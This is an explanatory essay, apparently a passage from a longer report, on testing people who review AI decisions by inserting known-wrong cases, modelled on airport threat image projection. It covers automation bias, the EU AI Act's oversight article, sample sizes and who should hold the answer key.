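The CTX 5000 plan let supervisors control the mix of correct and false alarms. The harmless images may not have stayed in routine use, since Stefani describes the later version of TIP only as projecting bags that contained bombs. But an airport doesn't need many harmless images, because real luggage supplies plenty of false alarms. The airport can record how often screeners clear real flagged bags and use a few inserted harmless images to check that the test images look real.

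If screeners see only the bags that the machine flags, it makes no sense to test them with images of unflagged bombs. The machine's misses are then a problem for whoever tests the machine, and the airport can reduce them only by changing the software or sending a sample of cleared bags to a person.

A cabin screener sees every bag, so all three tests are possible in principle. Which of them a TIP system can present depends on whether it adds the threat before or after the detection software examines the image. In the first case, the software can mark the projected bomb or miss it, as it would a real one. In the second, the bomb has no mark unless TIP adds one, and screeners might learn that an unmarked bomb is usually a test. It is unclear which order current checkpoint systems use, or whether they can add false alarms, so an airport would have to ask its supplier. The same applies to automated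 detection of guns and knives, which make up much of what TIP projects at checkpoints.

Letting the detection software decide which projected threats to mark keeps the test close to ordinary work, but it shows little about how well a screener catches the threats the machine misses. Suppose a screener sees 345 projected threats in half a year and the software marks 90 percent of them. Only about 35 would be unmarked, and a hit rate of 80 percent on those would have a margin of error of 13 points. If TIP left half of the threats unmarked, the margin would shrink to 6 points, but screeners would see the machine miss half of all threats and would probably search unmarked bags more carefully than usual. The airport could keep the natural mix and combine the results of all its screeners. With 100 screeners, it would have about 3,500 unmarked threats every six months, enough to show whether the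 workforce as a whole catches what the machine misses, but not which individuals do.

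## How reviewing AI decisions differs from screening baggage

The operators of the CTX 5000 saw the machine's alarm before making their own decision. Reviewers, the people who check an AI system's decision or recommendation before or after it takes effect, often work in the same order. A loan officer opens an application that the software recommends refusing, a benefits official confirms or reverses a proposed cut, and a radiologist looks at a scan with the AI's reading next to it. To test reviewers as airports test screeners, an employer would need inserted cases, which are prepared cases with a known right answer, placed unannounced among the real ones. The AI's recommendation would be wrong in some of them, to test whether the reviewer notices.

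### Careful agreement and habit look the same

Reviewers should usually agree with a system that is usually right, so their records look much the same whether they read each file or just click through. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 16 of them and also overrules 10 correct ones, for a total of 26 overrides and an agreement rate of 97.4 percent. A bored reviewer who overrules 26 recommendations at random has the same agreement rate but catches only about 0.5 of the 20 errors on average.

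In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log every override and the reasons for it. Those reasons might reveal that a reviewer was bored, but the log would not record the AI errors that reviewers, bored or not, had accepted.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of reviewers' agreements with the AI to look for rubber-stamping. That can work, but slowly. An expert who rechecks 100 agreements from each reviewer would find an average of two errors in the bored reviewer's sample and 0.4 in the careful reviewer's. About one time in four, the bored reviewer's sample would contain no more errors than the careful reviewer's. If both had received 25 inserted errors, the careful reviewer would have caught about 20, and the bored reviewer probably no more than one.

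Reviewers of AI decisions also get little feedback. An official who confirms a wrongful refusal may never hear about it unless the applicant complains. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it does make. With inserted cases, reviewers would have errors to find and would learn when they missed one. As at airports, it is uncertain whether this would make them better at catching real errors, so the argument for inserted cases is stronger for measuring their performance than for improving it.

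Invented errors are needed only when real errors are rare. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an expert who rechecks 300 files will find about 30 real errors to use instead.

### Who has suggested something similar

Phelps, Callen and colleagues (2018) took the idea from airports. In *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, they surveyed American academic radiologists about mixing invented cases, called "fictional patients", into a radiologist's ordinary work. The survey was about radiologists reading scans themselves, not checking an AI's reading. Of the 153 who replied, 31 percent thought real-time monitoring with fictional patients was a good idea and 44 percent did not. Only one in ten of those invited responded, so the figures may not represent the profession.

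The radiologists' preferences would also have weakened the test. Most preferred cases of typical difficulty, and only 27 percent wanted rare diseases, which people are presumably most likely to miss. When asked about other ways to control quality, 58 percent chose a limit on the number of cases per shift.

Phelps and colleagues state that projected weapons improve the detection of real ones, which goes further than the airport evidence. They also note that low prevalence seems to be a problem for radiologists only when fewer than 1 percent of cases contain the target. Many AI systems make errors more often than that, so their reviewers may not suffer much from the prevalence effect.

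On his blog Pluralistic (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow uses baggage screeners to explain why people are bad at supervising automated systems. He argues that screeners get plenty of practice at spotting water bottles but almost none at spotting weapons, and that it is biologically impossible to stay vigilant for rare events. That last claim is too strong, since screeners catch most projected threats even though these appear in only a few percent of bags.

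The ICO comes closest to proposing a test for AI reviewers. It suggests, as one option, "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that human input is meaningful, but it doesn't explain how to run or score them. None of these proposals includes a condition-by-condition comparison with the airport record, so the comparison that follows is an inference from that record, not an established finding.

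### Whether the airport's conditions hold

The entries in this table are judgements about typical workplaces, and a particular bank or hospital could differ.

| What made TIP workable | Loan refusals | Benefit decisions | AI readings of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester knows the right answer | For misread facts and broken lending rules | For clear rules on entitlement | When later tests settled the diagnosis |
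| The error is clear-cut | Less so when the question is credit risk | Less so when officials have discretion | Less so for borderline findings |
| The test looks like real work | If the officer never contacts applicants | If officials can't look up linked records | If the radiologist works apart from patients |
| The tester can withdraw it in time | If letters wait in a queue | If payments wait in a queue | If a message appears before anyone phones a ward |
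| Each person handles thousands of items | At large lenders with brief reviews | Seldom, if files are long | In mass screening programmes |
| An independent check exists | Experts can reopen old files | Experts can reopen old files, and some people appeal | Later diagnoses reveal some errors |

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

A projected pistol is always a threat, but people can disagree about whether a loan refusal was fair. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss a hiring system whose provider requires each minority group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the minimum. That is numerical evidence of unfairness, but the reviewer or a supervisor must often still decide whether the result is unfair.

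With so few applicants, the women's invitation rate could easily fall below the limit by chance. Even if every applicant had the same 35 percent chance of an invitation, this would happen in about 36 percent of such groups. A tester therefore couldn't reasonably mark a reviewer wrong for accepting the result.

The tester can choose clearer errors. Suppose two applications match in everything but the applicant's sex, and the system recommends inviting the man and rejecting the woman. At least one recommendation must be wrong, and a reviewer who sees both should object. The tester can also choose errors that don't involve fairness, such as reading an income of 24,000 as 2,400, ignoring a document that proves entitlement, or describing the left lung when the right one is abnormal.

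Some right answers become known only years later, and a few never do. A lender doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Even a default doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake, because a lender who accepts a 5 percent risk expects one such borrower in twenty to default. The tester should therefore judge the decision by the lender's rules and what was in the file at the time. To test reviewers of medical scans, a hospital can reuse old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but a tumour found two years later may not have been visible on the first image. Several experts would need to agree that it was visible before the hospital used the case as a test.

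With this solution, inserted cases would cover the errors that experts agree on but leave out many of the decisions that most need human judgement. If an employer penalised low scores, reviewers might look for misread incomes and neglect everything else, much as the Italian screeners stopped bags for bottles to protect their scores.

The test errors also have to resemble the system's own. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues that AI errors differ from human errors in their weirdness, since people can usually guess where another person will go wrong. A tester who invents plausible mistakes may therefore test reviewers on the wrong ones. Collecting errors the system has actually made would be better, but the collection would include only those somebody noticed, and a software update could suddenly make it out of date.

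### Hiding the test and withdrawing it

An invented file is much like a combined threat image, so it works only if the reviewer has nothing to check it against. A benefits official who can phone applicants or search another database might soon notice that the person in the file doesn't exist.

Reviewers may also soon learn to spot artificial scans. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* reports a 2025 experiment by Tordjman and colleagues with 264 synthetic chest X-rays and 17 experienced radiologists from 12 hospitals. The radiologists identified 41 percent of the synthetic images without warning, and 75 percent once they knew that some images were synthetic. The second figure is more relevant to a testing programme, because reviewers would know that tests exist. But they would be looking for disease rather than fakes, which should make the tests harder to spot.

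The radiologists looked at artificial images, which is a different task from catching a wrong AI reading of a real scan. A hospital could avoid this problem by using a former patient's real scan, with the identity changed, and altering only the AI's reading.

Another method is to alter the recommendation in a current applicant's file, as TIP projects a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag. The file then looks genuine, but this is riskier than using old or invented cases because the applicant could lose a loan if the software failed to restore the original recommendation. Even if the software works, the applicant has to wait while someone reviews the file again.

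Inserted cases are easy to withdraw if the software holds every decision for a short time, since it can stop them before a letter goes out. This is harder when the reviewer acts at once. In the survey by Phelps and colleagues, 84 percent of radiologists listed confusion when calling in abnormal results as a barrier, and 72 percent listed fear of liability in court. An immediate message that the case was a test would prevent most such calls. The organisation must also keep inserted cases out of its statistics and out of any data used to retrain the AI, which could otherwise learn the planted errors.

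### Fewer cases but better records

Few reviewers handle as many cases as a baggage screener. At an insertion rate of 2.9 percent, a reviewer who decides 20 files a day would see only about 70 inserted cases in half a year, too few to score that reviewer reliably. An employer might still learn a lot about a department by combining its reviewers' results.

Unlike bags, loan files are still available a week after the decision. Experts can recheck a random sample of accepted recommendations, find some real errors and test whether reviewers who scored high on inserted cases had accepted fewer of these errors. The experts would have to work without seeing the earlier decision, or they might simply agree with it too.

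Appeals are a poorer check because many people with a good case don't appeal. They also reveal mainly wrongful denials, since hardly anyone complains about a benefit they should not have received.

### Reading a recommendation instead of searching a picture

Most of the research behind TIP concerns people looking for an object in an image. A radiologist does something similar, but a loan officer reads a file and an AI's recommendation, and may miss an error because the recommendation sounds convincing. The tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called automation bias.

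*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people made decisions using a model's score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions because they anchored on the number. It also mentions a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Doctors can apparently do worse with a wrong recommendation than with none, so inattention isn't the only reason people miss an AI's errors.

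That makes it risky to assume that inserted errors would help reviewers for the same reason that inserted targets might help screeners. More frequent errors could help a reviewer whose attention drifts, but they may do little for one who reads every file and finds the AI persuasive. Inserted cases can still be used for measurement whether or not that explanation holds, because the reviewer either accepts the wrong recommendation or overrules it.

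The work also suggests having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the recommendation. If they recorded it, an employer could tell why a reviewer had accepted a wrongful refusal. A reviewer who first wrote "approve" had understood the case but deferred to the machine, while one who wrote "refuse" had misjudged the file. But this step takes time and changes the job, so an employer shouldn't add it only to the inserted cases, because it would reveal which cases were tests.

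### Reviewers who can't afford to disagree

When a screener presses the button, it usually takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time, whereas overruling an AI can create much more work and risk for the reviewer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a benign cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the result could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

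They argue that relying on such doctors shifts responsibility for safety away from the developers. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also warn against depending on clinicians' vigilance. A low score could make matters worse if a hospital blamed the doctor when the caseload had left no time to think.

Some people who review AI decisions barely check them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who rubber-stamped the rejection of every candidate the software had marked red. A manager weighed the scores, profiles and responses of successful candidates, but could reject others with a click. Inserting a test application from an excellent candidate, marked red, would expose the rubber-stamping, but it wouldn't show whether the manager was careless or had too little time.

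An employer can find out by comparing scores under different conditions. It could give reviewers a lighter caseload on randomly chosen days and see whether they catch more inserted errors. If they do, the caseload is at least part of the problem. Comparing airport scores has already shown that screeners missed more threats late in busy sessions. Reviewers' authority to overrule the system is harder to vary, but if their own notes are right and their final decisions are wrong, the employer should ask what happens to people who use that authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding should not harm reviewers' careers where managers measure throughput.

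If reviewers still miss most inserted errors even when they have enough time and authority, it may be better to stop relying on them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price to give clinicians clear and limited roles for now. In the long run, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that doesn't need constant oversight from clinicians.

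### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in credit scoring, public administration, hiring and medicine. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

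The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
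- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as reviewer training and a stop button. Researchers could instead watch reviewers use the system and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and correctly override them. A checklist is cheap, but a benefits office could pass it even if its staff accepted every error. The empirical test costs more, needs expertise in such studies and may not carry over to another workplace.

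Inserting test cases would let an employer run a version of the empirical test during ordinary work. The employer could repeat it after a software update or a change of staff, two of the cases in which Langer and colleagues consider it unclear whether to test again. The results would give evidence about automation bias and the ability to override, but not about the stop button. They also wouldn't show why a reviewer failed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) links Article 14 to several conditions for effective oversight, including the power to influence the system, access to the relevant knowledge and self-control. A reviewer who lacks any one of these could get the same low score.

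Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. For high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

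Systems in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system for years without Article 14 applying to the people who review its refusals.

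## Designing an inserted-case test for people who review AI decisions

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant or refuse each application. Fifty reviewers each check 800 recommendations a month and can overrule them before any letter goes out. The system is wrong about 2 percent of the time. To measure how many of these errors the reviewers catch, the office adds inserted cases, which make up 3 percent of each reviewer's caseload. Each reviewer gets about 24 a month, 12 with a correct AI decision and 12 with a wrong one. The office and its figures are invented, but airports have already faced most of the choices it has to make.

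Few published results show what catch rate the office should expect. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors now review most AI research and development at the companies that build the most advanced models, and pass possible problems to people. Nobody has published a comparable test of those people. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in the main American food benefit programme, assuming that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors flagged to them and spend five minutes on each flag. An inserted-case test could replace the assumed 80 percent with a measured rate.

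### Choosing the errors that count

The office first needs a written list of the errors it expects reviewers to catch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a good starting point by defining a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back. In a benefits office, a defect might be a misread income, an ignored payslip or a rule applied to the wrong kind of household.

It makes sense to start with a short list of clear errors, which reviewers will rarely dispute, and to report the result as the catch rate for those errors only, since the list leaves out cases that need discretion. A longer list would cover more of the job, but reviewers would sometimes have good reasons to disagree with the answer key. If reviewers often challenge the key and experts side with them, the listed errors aren't clear enough to score.

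The mix of errors affects the score, just as the share of bombs in a TIP library does. The office should fix its mix in advance, for example six wrongful refusals and six wrongful approvals per reviewer each month. It needs both kinds of error because reviewers may check only one type of decision, like the hiring managers in the ICO's example.

The test also covers only what reaches a reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends measuring detection from end to end, including gaps in the AI monitors' coverage and the monitors' own failures. In this example, all applications reach a reviewer. If the software sent only 60 percent of its wrong decisions to reviewers, and they caught 80 percent of those, the office would catch 48 percent of the software's wrong decisions.

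### Building and renewing the stock

Closed files are probably the best source of test cases. The office can change the applicant's identity and either keep an error the AI system made or replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Real errors are more representative, but inserted errors can cover kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

The stock of test cases should include files with missing information as well as files with wrong information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial AI review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All of the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a test that contains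 only misread incomes can't show whether they would notice that the AI system had left a child out of the household.

Two experts should decide each case separately, without seeing the AI system's recommendation, and the office should drop any case on which they disagree.

A reviewer who sees 24 inserted cases a month sees 288 a year, so a stock of 300 would last about a year before cases began to repeat. But the 50 reviewers together would see 1,200 inserted cases a month, so each case would appear about four times a month across the office. Reviewers talk to each other, as the Italian screeners did about "the three balls". With 600 cases, each would appear about twice a month, and the stock would last each reviewer about two years. After that, the office would need nearly 300 new cases a year to avoid repeats, so replacing at least a tenth of the stock each year, as the airport does with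 its images, would be far too slow.

The office can check whether reviewers have become familiar with the inserted cases by comparing their detection rates on new cases and older ones of similar difficulty. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors that have been in the stock for a year but only 75 percent of the new ones, they have probably learned the old cases. The office could also retire its easiest cases when scores approach the maximum, as Buser and colleagues advise airports to do. It should record the date of that change, because a harder stock will lower everyone's score.

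### Mixing correct and incorrect decisions

A reviewer who overruled every recommendation would catch all 12 wrong decisions, but would also overrule the 12 correct ones, which would reveal the strategy. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so his figures can't show whether the system with 71 catches was better at spotting problems or just flagged more.

Half of the 24 inserted decisions are correct, so a reviewer who recognises an inserted case still doesn't know whether the AI system was wrong. Inserting 24 wrong decisions would double the data on missed errors, but a reviewer who recognised one would then know it was wrong.

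A mix of 18 wrong and 6 correct decisions is a reasonable compromise, because real cases also provide evidence about wrongful overrides. If a reviewer overrules 20 real recommendations in a month, an expert can recheck them all in under two hours at five minutes each. The inserted correct decisions are then needed mainly to disguise the tests and to check that the inserted cases look real. If they do, reviewers should overrule the correct ones about as often as they overrule correct recommendations in real files. The FAA's plan for the CTX 5000 included a similar check with harmless bags.

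Inserted errors also make wrong decisions more common. A reviewer's 776 real cases contain about 16 errors, and the 12 inserted errors bring the total to about 28 in 800, or 3.4 percent instead of 2. TIP increases the frequency of guns far more, but even this smaller increase could make reviewers more alert than they would be without the test.

### Inserting cases and withdrawing them

The software should give each case an independent 3 percent chance of being a test, so that reviewers can't use past cases to predict the next test. The monthly number of tests will then usually fall between 15 and 33. If every 33rd case were a test, reviewers could predict the tests by counting. Placing exactly 24 tests at random positions each month would be better, but with immediate feedback, a reviewer who had been told of 24 tests by the 20th of the month would know that the remaining cases that month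 were real.

This office holds letters overnight before sending them. The software can remove the inserted cases during that time, and someone should confirm each evening that the number removed equals the number inserted. If the numbers differ by even one, the office should hold the letters until it finds the missing case.

The time reviewers spend on each case may show that they recognise the tests. If they spend five minutes on a real file and one minute on an inserted file of the same length, they have found a clue that the designers missed.

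### Telling staff about the test

The office should tell reviewers that tests occur but not which cases are tests, as airports do with TIP. Reviewers may work more carefully because they know about the tests, but that doesn't spoil the measurement as long as the programme continues.

In Britain this is also a matter of data protection law. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* says employers must inform workers about monitoring except in very exceptional circumstances, such as when telling them would hinder an investigation into suspected crime or gross misconduct. A programme that reviewers know about doesn't seem to be covert monitoring in the ICO's sense, even if they aren't told which cases are inserted. Running the programme without telling them about it would be very hard to justify.

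Employers should also seek and record the views of workers or their trade union early, unless there is a good reason not to. They must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before any monitoring that is likely to put workers at high risk. The ICO's examples of high risk include performance management that could cost workers money. If a low score could affect pay, the office should complete the assessment before it inserts the first case.

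The office must also decide how it will use the results. If it tells reviewers that the scores will guide team training, it can't simply start using them for dismissals later. It should let reviewers see and challenge their results, which may also reveal mistakes in the answer key. Reviewers can formally request the personal information that monitoring has produced, and the office needs to plan for these requests because a full answer might identify cases that are still in use.

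The office should also tell reviewers how often the AI system is wrong. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI model checked drafts written by another. When Lijo told the model that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but an office that exaggerates its system's accuracy may lead its reviewers to check less.

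### When to give feedback

The benefits office can wait to report a hit, whereas an airport has to do so at once, because the office's decisions don't take effect until the letter goes out.

Immediate feedback would stop reviewers from contacting a fictional applicant, but it has the same drawbacks for measurement as it does at airports. Weekly feedback avoids most of them. A trainer can show each reviewer the errors they missed and explain them, and the office can use retired cases in the training course. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases that are known to be wrong.

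Without feedback, the score would reflect ordinary work more accurately, but reviewers would spend time on tests from which they learned nothing. An office might accept this for a trial of a month or two.

If catch rates jump on the day after each feedback session and then fall back, the feedback is mostly reminding people to pay attention. The office should then give team members their sessions on different days, so that they aren't all most alert at the same time.

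### What the scores can show

Each reviewer's catch rate is the share of inserted wrong decisions that the reviewer overruled. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for a catch rate of 80 percent, calculated with the Wilson method because the smallest sample is so small.

| Whose score | Inserted errors | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer after one month | 12 | 52 to 94% |
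| One reviewer after eight months | 96 | 71 to 87% |
| 50 reviewers together after one month | 600 | 77 to 83% |

(Nobody can catch exactly 80 percent of 12 errors, but a reviewer who catches nine or ten is close.)

After one month, the office can estimate its team's catch rate to within about 3 points, but it can't yet tell whether a single reviewer is mediocre or excellent. One reviewer would need 50 months to see 600 inserted errors. Hofer and Schwaninger likewise recommended aggregating TIP data to get a large enough sample.

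The airport standard for decisions with consequences was a reliability of 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 TIP events. At 12 a month, that would be 13 to 27 months. The office should calculate how many cases it needs from its own results, because reviewers may differ from one another more than screeners did, and it would then need fewer. Part-time reviewers would take longer. At the airport, the share of screeners with fewer than 20 events in a half-year rose from 4 to 10 percent over four years, partly because more screeners were also working in other areas.

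The range for the whole team assumes that the 600 results are independent. They wouldn't be if the office saved money by giving all 50 reviewers the same 12 errors each month. The score would then depend heavily on whether those 12 happened to be easy. A standard correction shows how much information is left:

*effective number of results = number of results / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of reviewers who see each case, and *r* is the correlation between two reviewers' results on the same case. With *k* at 50 and *r* at only 0.1, the 600 results give about as much information as 102 independent ones. The range widens to 71 to 87 percent, which is no narrower than the range for one reviewer after eight months. Reviewers who warn each other about a test also make their results less independent. The software should therefore draw a separate random selection of test cases for each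 reviewer from a large stock.

If each inserted test case takes five minutes, each reviewer spends two of about 67 hours a month on them, and the team spends 100 hours a month. If two experts each take 20 minutes to check a new case, checking 300 new cases adds 200 hours a year. The total is 1,400 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job.

A falling catch rate doesn't always mean that reviewers have got worse. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker weighs the time spent checking against the cost of letting an error through. Below a certain error rate, which can be called the break-even rate, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, a worker who knows how often the AI system is wrong checks just enough to let errors through at the break-even rate, however accurate the system is. It follows that:

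*catch rate = 1 − (break-even rate / AI system's error rate)*

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and leads to a loss of ten hours if it gets through, and the break-even rate is about 0.85 percent. If the AI system's error rate fell from 4 to 2 percent, the catch rate would fall from 79 to 58 percent, but the same number of errors would get through. Inserted cases could have the opposite effect on the catch rate. If they raised the share of wrong decisions from 2 to 3.4 percent and reviewers adjusted, the model would predict a catch rate of 75 percent instead of 58. Nobody has tested these predictions on people, and real reviewers may not be so calculating. Still, the office should report how many wrong decisions get through as well as the catch rate. With an error rate of 2 percent and a catch rate of 80 percent, about three wrong decisions per reviewer would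 get through each month, or 155 for the team.

### Comparing the score with real decisions

The office can ask experts to recheck a random sample of real applications, without seeing the earlier decisions, instead of running covert tests. Lijo also calls for a blind audit after the worker has finished.

Rechecking 2,500 of the month's 38,800 real applications would take the experts about 208 hours and should turn up about 50 wrong recommendations. If reviewers had already overruled 40 of the 50, the catch rate for real errors would be 80 percent, with a range of 67 to 89 percent, which would be consistent with the result for inserted cases. If reviewers had overruled only 25, the inserted errors would be too easy to catch or too easy to recognise as tests, and the office should stop quoting the score as the share of real errors caught.

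A smaller audit can still detect useless reviewing, but little else. Lijo gives a formula for an audit that finds no errors. After *k* clean files, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k*. So 300 clean files rule out an error rate above about 1 percent among accepted decisions. If reviewers accepted everything, the rate would be 2 percent, and the audit would almost certainly find an error. But it couldn't distinguish a team that lets through 0.4 percent from one that lets through 0.8 percent.

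The office should set the sample size and the acceptable error rate before it sees any results. The ICO expects organisations that test an AI system to document these two figures and to report the results to senior management.

### Acting on the result

When a team scores low, the office should first look at the conditions of the job. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests ways to measure several of these conditions. Managers can compare the time reviewers need with the time they get, look for information missing from the decision records and test how many planted errors reviewers catch without the AI system's help. A team that catches 90 percent of errors unaided but 60 percent with a recommendation on the screen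 may be deferring to the system, and doesn't need a course on benefit rules.

If nearly everyone misses the same cases, the office should change the instructions or the way the software displays the file. If different people miss different cases, a second reviewer would help. Two reviewers who each catch 80 percent of errors, and whose misses are independent, would together catch 96 percent. Litvak saw something similar with AI systems, whose combined output caught 93 of the 100 planted errors.

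If the office can't give every case enough time, it could require individual approval only for large payments and vulnerable applicants, and monitor the rest for exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends dividing oversight by stakes in this way. The office would have to accept more undetected errors in the cases it only monitors.

Judging an individual reviewer takes more months of data. Suppose the office set a monthly pass mark of 80 percent, so that a reviewer had to catch at least 10 of the 12 errors. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 85 percent would fail about one month in four, and would have a 91 percent chance of failing at least once in eight months. Even if all 50 reviewers had a true catch rate of 80 percent, in about six months out of ten at least one of them would catch half the errors or fewer. A bad month justifies a conversation and perhaps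 a closer look at some real files, but not a penalty.

The office doesn't need to wait eight months to act on very poor results, because a reviewer who catches none of the 12 is almost certainly not checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same point about a reviewer who never overrules a system with known errors. The office should quickly recheck that reviewer's recent decisions, because they may have cost applicants money. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for this, and mentions the case of "one rogue human reviewer". Any disciplinary step can wait until the reviewer has had a chance to explain.

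The office should also watch what happens after it acts. If the catch rate rises but wrongful overrides and the backlog rise with it, reviewers may be protecting their scores, as the Italian screeners did by stopping bags for bottles. If the catch rate rises but the audit of real decisions shows no improvement, reviewers have more likely learned to spot the tests.

### Who should hold the answer key

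The reviewers' own manager knows the files best and would be the cheapest choice to hold the answer key, but would look good if the team scored well. The AI system's supplier could insert cases easily, but has an interest in showing that human review makes its product safe. An internal audit unit that doesn't report to the head of the review team is a better choice. A small office without such a unit could ask another office to hold the key.

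Airports offer some precedent for central control. The FAA's design let only the agency's own security managers change the image library. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) lists the library approved for use on the country's screening equipment, which suggests that airports don't simply choose their own images. But central control does little good if people share passwords, as they did on the CTX machines. The audit unit should keep the key in a separate system that records everyone who opens it. The case files should contain nothing that marks them as tests.

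Litvak published his papers, the planted errors and the results so that other researchers could build on them. Publishing these makes sense for a benchmark but would ruin a test of staff. Someone outside the audit unit should still recheck part of the answer key each year, because a wrong answer in it would count against every reviewer who got that case right.

The unit also has to notice when tests stop or results go missing, which TSA had no regular way of doing before 2016. If someone switches the program off, there are no failed tests to count, so the unit should use the number of cases each reviewer handled, taken from the office's ordinary case system, to calculate how many tests they should have had. For a reviewer who handled 800 cases, a total below 15 tests should be investigated, and zero means something is broken. The whole team should see about 1,200 inserted cases a month, and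 chance alone would rarely take the total below 1,130.

The software should open a record for each inserted case when it selects the case, so that missing results can be counted. The office should publish the number missing along with the score. If a month's test included 600 wrong decisions, and reviewers caught 80 percent of the 540 with recorded results, the catch rate for all 600 could be anywhere from 72 to 82 percent. Results are most likely to go missing on busy days or during software faults, when reviewers may also miss more, so the true rate could well be near the lower end.
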